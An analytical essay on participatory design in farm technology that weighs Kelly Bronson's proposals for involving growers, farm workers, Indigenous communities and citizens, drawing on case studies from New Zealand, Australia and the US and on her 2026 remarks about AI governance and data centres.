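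There is less evidence from the people who build and fund farm technology. *Optimizing Stewardship of the Land* (Marquis, 2024), a University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, draws on 2023 interviews with 18 people in the Canadian industry, including founders, engineers, consultants and venture capitalists. About half farmed or had significant experience growing up around farming, so ignorance of farm life is not a good explanation for what they build.

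One founder was developing robots for Prairie farms of more than 3,000 acres, and Marquis takes this as support for Bronson's claim that designers build for industrial monoculture. This is a clear example, but only one, and the interviews mainly concerned how people in the industry imagine environmental sustainability. Bronson supervised the thesis and Rotz was on its committee, so it is not an independent test of their views. Another company in the study was building a robot to pick mushrooms. Mushrooms are not a commodity grain, but mushroom farms offer a large international market and a uniform product, since retailers wanted mushrooms at exactly 55 millimetres.

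The thesis quotes a venture capitalist who explained that so many start-ups fail that the survivors must bring in "financial returns that are large enough to overcome all the failures". Marquis argues that this favours products a company can sell to as many users as possible. A tool for farms that each grow twenty vegetables in a different way might earn its makers a modest living and still be a poor investment for a venture capital fund. A founder who listened to those growers and understood exactly what they need could still be unable to raise the money to build it.

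## Who should take part in design, and whether inclusion works

Even a start-up with enough money to build for small growers would first have to find out what they want. In the 2018 paper, Bronson argued that engineers and technical officials can't do this alone, because their training and experience don't prepare them to foresee a tool's wider ethical and political effects. She wanted others to take part while the design could still change, with neglected rights holders given priority.

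### Who counts as a rights holder

Bronson uses "rights holders" to mean people whose livelihoods depend on decisions about a technology, while stakeholders need only have an interest in it. An investor in a tractor company is a stakeholder but can sell the shares and buy others, whereas someone who farms for a living can't change livelihoods so easily.

A farm labourer fits the definition best. If a public grant pays for a strawberry-picking robot, the labourer may lose a job because of a decision made far away. Yet Bronson's 2018 advice on recruitment mentions small landholders and alternative producers but not labourers.

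An organic grower fits too, though less directly. A nitrogen tool for conventional wheat can harm an organic farm later, rather than as soon as it goes on sale, if it helps neighbouring farms expand and bid up land prices, or if it uses research money that could have gone to work on clover.

An Indigenous community may depend on land and water that farms also use, but livelihood is only one basis for its claim to a say in design. In Canada, "rights holder" often refers to Indigenous peoples with Aboriginal or treaty rights, which the constitution recognises whether or not anyone earns a living from them. Bronson's definition alone would make a First Nation's say depend on how its members make their living. The community could reasonably object to being invited as just another group of producers.

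Consumers are stakeholders but not usually rights holders. Bronson still invites citizens in general in her 2018 proposals, so livelihood can't be her only reason for including people. The other reason is democratic, since city dwellers can also have views on what sort of countryside they want.

The hardest case is the large grain farmer, because someone with 5,000 acres of canola also depends for a living on rules about farm data, repairs and subsidies, and so meets the definition as fully as the organic grower does. Only the history of who has been left out can justify putting the organic grower first. Bronson appeals to that history, but organisers would need evidence to apply it, because small farms are not always neglected. A wealthy couple with a hobby vineyard, for example, would probably have no trouble getting a hearing.

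Who should have priority may also depend on the issue. Designers already build tools for the grain farmer's crops, so the organic grower has the better claim to priority in deciding which crops to design for. But the grain farmer may have just as little power over access to data, since even the farmers for whom Monsanto designed FieldScripts could not see how it generated its recommendations.

### The three proposals

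In a 2018 paper, Bronson made three practical suggestions, adapted from a study of New Zealand dairying by Callum Eastwood and colleagues. She described who should talk to whom and by what methods, but said much less about what would make a company or ministry act on the result.

First, the department would bring together farmers and other citizens, deliberately recruiting small landholders and alternative producers. It could hold a workshop or a citizens' jury, in which a small group of lay people hears evidence, questions experts and then gives its view. Bronson wanted methods that draw out criticism and do not aim for consensus. This makes sense when some participants are heavily outnumbered, because if nineteen grain farmers and one market gardener have to agree on a statement, the gardener's objection will probably be left out.

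The department would have a list of concerns and risks, which it could then ignore. To prevent this, it could promise in advance to answer each objection in writing before it releases any money. Officials might still fund the seeder, but they would have to explain publicly why a machine for large farms was a good use of the grant.

Second, the organisers would write a plain-language report on what people wanted from new technology and give it to companies that take part in publicly funded research. A company might respond if it learned of customers it had missed, such as growers who want software for organic certification records. If people wanted something unprofitable, the company would have little reason to act unless its grant required it to. Companies would be free to ignore the report when developing privately funded products.

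Third, designers would work directly with farmers and others. Bronson's examples were open innovation, where developers share problems and ideas with outsiders; user-centred design, where they build around what users need; and online comments on public-sector projects at an early stage. Designers might change a prototype without a rule requiring it, because they can see for themselves when a machine doesn't suit someone's field. But this method mainly reaches people who would use the machine, so it can miss labourers the machine would replace. Also, by the time there is a prototype to try, someone has usually decided what kind of machine to build.

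### What happened in practice

Eastwood and colleagues reviewed published studies of New Zealand projects on dairy technology and interviewed ten people who knew the field well. Farmers and technology developers had taken part in workshops, but the wider community had hardly been involved. Efforts to reach the public included open days and media articles, which mostly tell people about a technology. Interviewees said the industry had seen little need to involve the community and had found it difficult.

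Social scientists worked on some of the projects, but mainly to study whether farmers would adopt the tools. Some projects could change course midway, but only in response to technical performance. None of the projects had set out to apply responsible innovation, and many began before the approach was well known. The study therefore shows how little inclusion happens when nobody plans for it, not that inclusion fails.

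CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and New Zealand's AgResearch later tried to apply the approach deliberately. Together they studied responsible innovation in their digital farming programmes and held four online workshops. *Responsible digital agri-food innovation in Australian and New Zealand public research organisations* (2022) concluded that practice lagged behind the approach's "full, perhaps idealised, potential", and that its value could not be taken for granted without institutional support.

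Jakku, Fleming and colleagues (2023), in *Disruption disrupted?*, also drew on four workshops, held between May and August 2020, and found a mismatch between aspirations, rhetoric and practice. They recommended changing how research organisations measure and reward performance. A scientist whose promotion depends on papers and patents has little reason to spend a month listening to growers. The two papers probably describe the same workshops, so they are best treated as one piece of evidence. Jakku and colleagues had worked in the programmes they judged, which makes their criticism more believable, since insiders might be expected to flatter their own programmes.

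An American team went further in deciding whom to invite. According to *Rethinking 'responsibility' in precision agriculture innovation* (2023), researchers from four universities were building an AI system to advise farmers on nitrogen and phosphorus. Their advisory board included farmers and farm workers from South Dakota and Vermont, technology developers, and civil society groups. The team consulted the board once a year and reported that the conversations helped shape its research.

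One team member summed up the project's goals by asking whether information, incentives or both would change farmers' behaviour. This question assumes that farmers are the ones who need to change. An annual meeting can improve the advice farmers receive, but is less likely to lead anyone to challenge that assumption. The team recommended that future projects give members ways to see how power and privilege affect design.

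### When growers changed a design

The most detailed evidence comes from MaaraTech, a project funded by the New Zealand government to develop robots and other tools for fruit growing. For *Intellectual property meets transdisciplinary co-design*, Burch, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed members of the team and followed three of its inventions.

Growers clearly changed the design of the Barracuda, a pair of pruning shears for grapevines. They had warned that an automated pruner might cut the wires that support the vines, so an engineer designed a blade that would prune the vines without cutting the wires. The growers had no formal power over the engineer, who simply learned something useful from them.

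But the growers advised on how to automate pruning, not whether to. Growers and industry partners also attended MaaraTech's design workshops, while supervisors, trainers and workers took part later, through interviews with social scientists. A vineyard worker might have raised a problem other than the wires, such as who would get the remaining work and at what pay.

Intellectual property made even talking with growers difficult. Researchers were contractually required to keep potential inventions secret until they were legally protected, because companies wanted protection before investing. One senior researcher said he wanted to test a device on a farm but couldn't show it to the growers there, so the team couldn't learn whether it was what the growers expected.

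The Barracuda's engineer had shown versions of it at meetings where not everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement. This could have ruined a patent application, but the design turned out not to be new enough to patent. The project also released software for labelling farm images under an open-source licence, which was an easy decision because the team didn't think the software had commercial value. Burch and colleagues accept that projects will have intellectual property, but they want researchers to weigh protecting it against their duties to the people helping them.

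To follow Bronson's third proposal, a project therefore needs to settle its rules on secrecy before it invites anyone to take part. Confidentiality agreements might let growers see a prototype, but could also stop them from discussing it with their neighbours, who may know more about the problem.

### What the public might say

Bronson's first proposal also includes citizens who don't farm. Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *You're opening Pandora's Box*, give some idea of what such people might say. In late 2023 they held 90-minute online discussions with twelve groups, 67 Australians in all. Half the groups were in cities and half in farming regions, and most participants had no direct connection to agriculture. Each group discussed imagined cases of fully automated fruit and poultry farms.

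Participants often shared values but drew opposite conclusions from them. Some thought robots would free migrant workers from exploitation, while others worried about what would happen to workers who lost their jobs. Some expected automation to reduce water and fertiliser use, and others expected it to spread monoculture. Many distrusted companies' motives and feared that small farms would be priced out.

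When the researchers polled the groups, 64% agreed that full automation of fruit and vegetable growing was justified as a sustainability measure, and 52% agreed that it was justified as a business measure. Fewer, 43%, agreed that it was appropriate to prioritise bigger, fully automated farms, while 31% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

That last result counts against the expectation that public deliberation will favour small farms, since more people supported the bigger farms than opposed them, even after discussing corporate power. The question mentioned higher profits, lower resource use and cheaper food but no drawbacks, which probably raised support, though asking about full automation may have put some people off. With 67 participants the percentages are rough, but they show that a democratic process could well reject the outcome Bronson would prefer.

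The discussions also showed why it matters who takes part. Participants mentioned Pacific Islander farm workers when they talked about exploitation, but tended to think of Australians when they talked about new skilled jobs. Sassano and colleagues concluded that migrant farm workers should take part in deliberations. Someone who picks fruit on a temporary visa might want the technician's job that participants had imagined for an Australian.

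### Rose and Chilvers's criticism

Rose and Chilvers (2018), in *Agriculture 4.0*, welcomed the proposals from Bronson and from Eastwood and colleagues but thought they did not go far enough, because both applied existing ideas about responsible innovation to farming without developing them. Rose and Chilvers also found little, if any, evidence that anyone had tested a responsible innovation framework in smart farming to see whether it changed what innovators did.

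The first criticism is mostly fair, since Bronson's proposals adapt those of Eastwood and colleagues, who had adapted the four general dimensions of responsible innovation. But she also used the history of Canadian seed research to argue that inclusion should begin with producers whom earlier innovation had harmed, rather than with a general invitation to farmers and citizens.

The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Rose and Chilvers suggested trying a draft framework with design teams, watching whether their work changed, and then revising the framework. A convincing test would also need similar teams working without it. The later studies describe particular projects without making this comparison, so they can't show how much difference the approach made.

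Rose and Chilvers also wanted a wider idea of inclusion. Researchers usually choose a technology and then invite people to an event about it. But farmers also discuss technology at livestock markets, with vets and seed merchants, on social media and in their own groups, and some develop low-tech alternatives. Rose and Chilvers proposed mapping these activities so that innovators could learn from people who never come to a workshop. This would help include growers who have no spare day in harvest season, but would be less useful for labourers who are afraid to criticise an employer where others can read it.

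Bronson, Eastwood and Rose later co-wrote an editorial. Fielke, Bronson and colleagues (2022), in *A call to expand disciplinary boundaries*, criticised digital "solutionism", roughly treating social problems as though technology could fix them. They argued that social science can challenge dominant power dynamics and help make research policy and technology design more inclusive.

The editorial emphasized power more than Bronson's three proposals had. But giving social scientists a central role doesn't necessarily give farm workers one. A sociologist on a design team can point out that the workers are missing, but can't speak for them. The New Zealand dairy projects also show how easily a social scientist's job can become studying adoption.

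### Consultation without power

Participants who can't affect the funding or the design may have given up working days only to help a company say it listened. Rose (2025) raised a similar worry in *Ethical considerations in designing technologies for the agri food sector*, asking whether researchers act on citizens' views or just seek public acceptance and adoption.

The Australians in Sassano and colleagues' study talked readily about the ethics of farm robots, but many expected to have no influence, and most seemed resigned to companies deciding the future of food. If people expect to have no influence, those with the strongest objections may not bother to take part in design.

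The Barracuda shows that people without formal power can still change a design. Such influence works best when designers and growers want the same thing, as when nobody wanted a pruner that cut wires. It offers much less to a worker who doesn't want the pruner at all, because that conflicts with the project's purpose.

Bronson's best reply to such conflicts is to use public money. A ministry can write stage-gates into a grant and withhold the next payment if a company ignores a serious problem that participants have raised. It can also give small growers and farm workers seats on the committee that chooses projects, so they could influence what companies build before anyone makes a prototype. For a privately funded product such as FieldScripts, governments would need ordinary regulation, such as rules on access to farm data.

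Giving participants power creates a problem, because nobody elected them. If a jury of twenty people could veto a fertiliser spreader that reduces runoff and that thousands of grain farmers want, those farmers could fairly ask what gave the jury that right. Rose and Chilvers also noted that innovators worry about delays and about releasing sensitive information. A reasonable compromise would leave the final decision to an elected minister, who would have to publish reasons for rejecting the jury's advice and so could not quietly ignore it.

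Researchers could also start with a different goal. *Digital revolution for the agroecological transition of food systems* describes an interdisciplinary group that used responsible innovation to plan research linking digital technology and agroecology. The group met monthly for 18 months and proposed three lines of research to make digital tools serve agroecology and local food systems. Its mandate already included agroecology, which weakens this example as evidence for deliberation. But the example suggests that whoever writes the mandate may have more influence than anyone who joins the discussion later.

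### Bronson on AI governance in 2026

Bronson has since extended her argument from farm tools to AI more generally. On 18 November 2026, she appeared on *Wonks and War Rooms*, a podcast hosted by Elizabeth Dubois. According to the episode page, PolCommTech's *The Environment and AI with Kelly Bronson* (2026), she believes that hype keeps industry and engineers in charge of decisions. This hype includes promises that AI will solve global hunger and talk of the "probability of doom", the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

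Both kinds of talk could plausibly have this effect. Stopping to consult farm workers looks irresponsible if AI is about to end hunger. If AI might kill everyone, decisions about it can seem too technical for anyone but the people who build it. But fear of catastrophe can also lead people to demand that governments take decisions away from companies. Even if talk of doom helps engineers keep control, that isn't evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

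Bronson's example of hype was the fully autonomous greenhouse. She would want growers, workers and neighbours to discuss whether a greenhouse without staff is a good aim before engineers ask how to grow lettuce in one. They might decide that it is. One grower in her survey with Larkin praised a partly automated greenhouse.

The interview also covered the energy and water that large data centres use. According to PolCommTech, Bronson argued that counting only electricity or carbon narrows both the problem and the possible solutions. She said companies often put data centres on Indigenous land and in communities that mining and other extraction have already harmed. She wanted assessments to cover AI's whole life cycle, from mining and manufacturing to labour and data.

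This resembles her complaint that researchers judge farm tools by narrow measures. The episode page lists the 2026 review of precision agriculture's environmental benefits as "Jane Bronson's recent work", apparently a mistake for Kelly. If the review is Kelly Bronson's, it is less independent of Orzel's thesis, which she supervised, than it appears.

Global News' *What are AI data centres?* reports that Canada's AI strategy includes plans to build more data centres, and that many Canadians have objected because of the effects on the environment and communities. Bronson argued that the strategy treats AI as a public good without examining whether it is one. According to the French version of the episode page, PolCommTech's *L’environnement et l’IA avec Kelly Bronson* (2026), the main thing she finds missing is a governance process that involves communities and workers in defining what counts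 as strategic value.

Officials might call a data centre strategic because it keeps computing power in Canada. A nearby First Nation might care more about its water, and local workers about how many jobs will remain after construction. Bronson's process would let them argue about the project's purpose as well as its side effects. They would have real influence only if they took part before the government committed its money, and if the government were willing to change or drop the plan.
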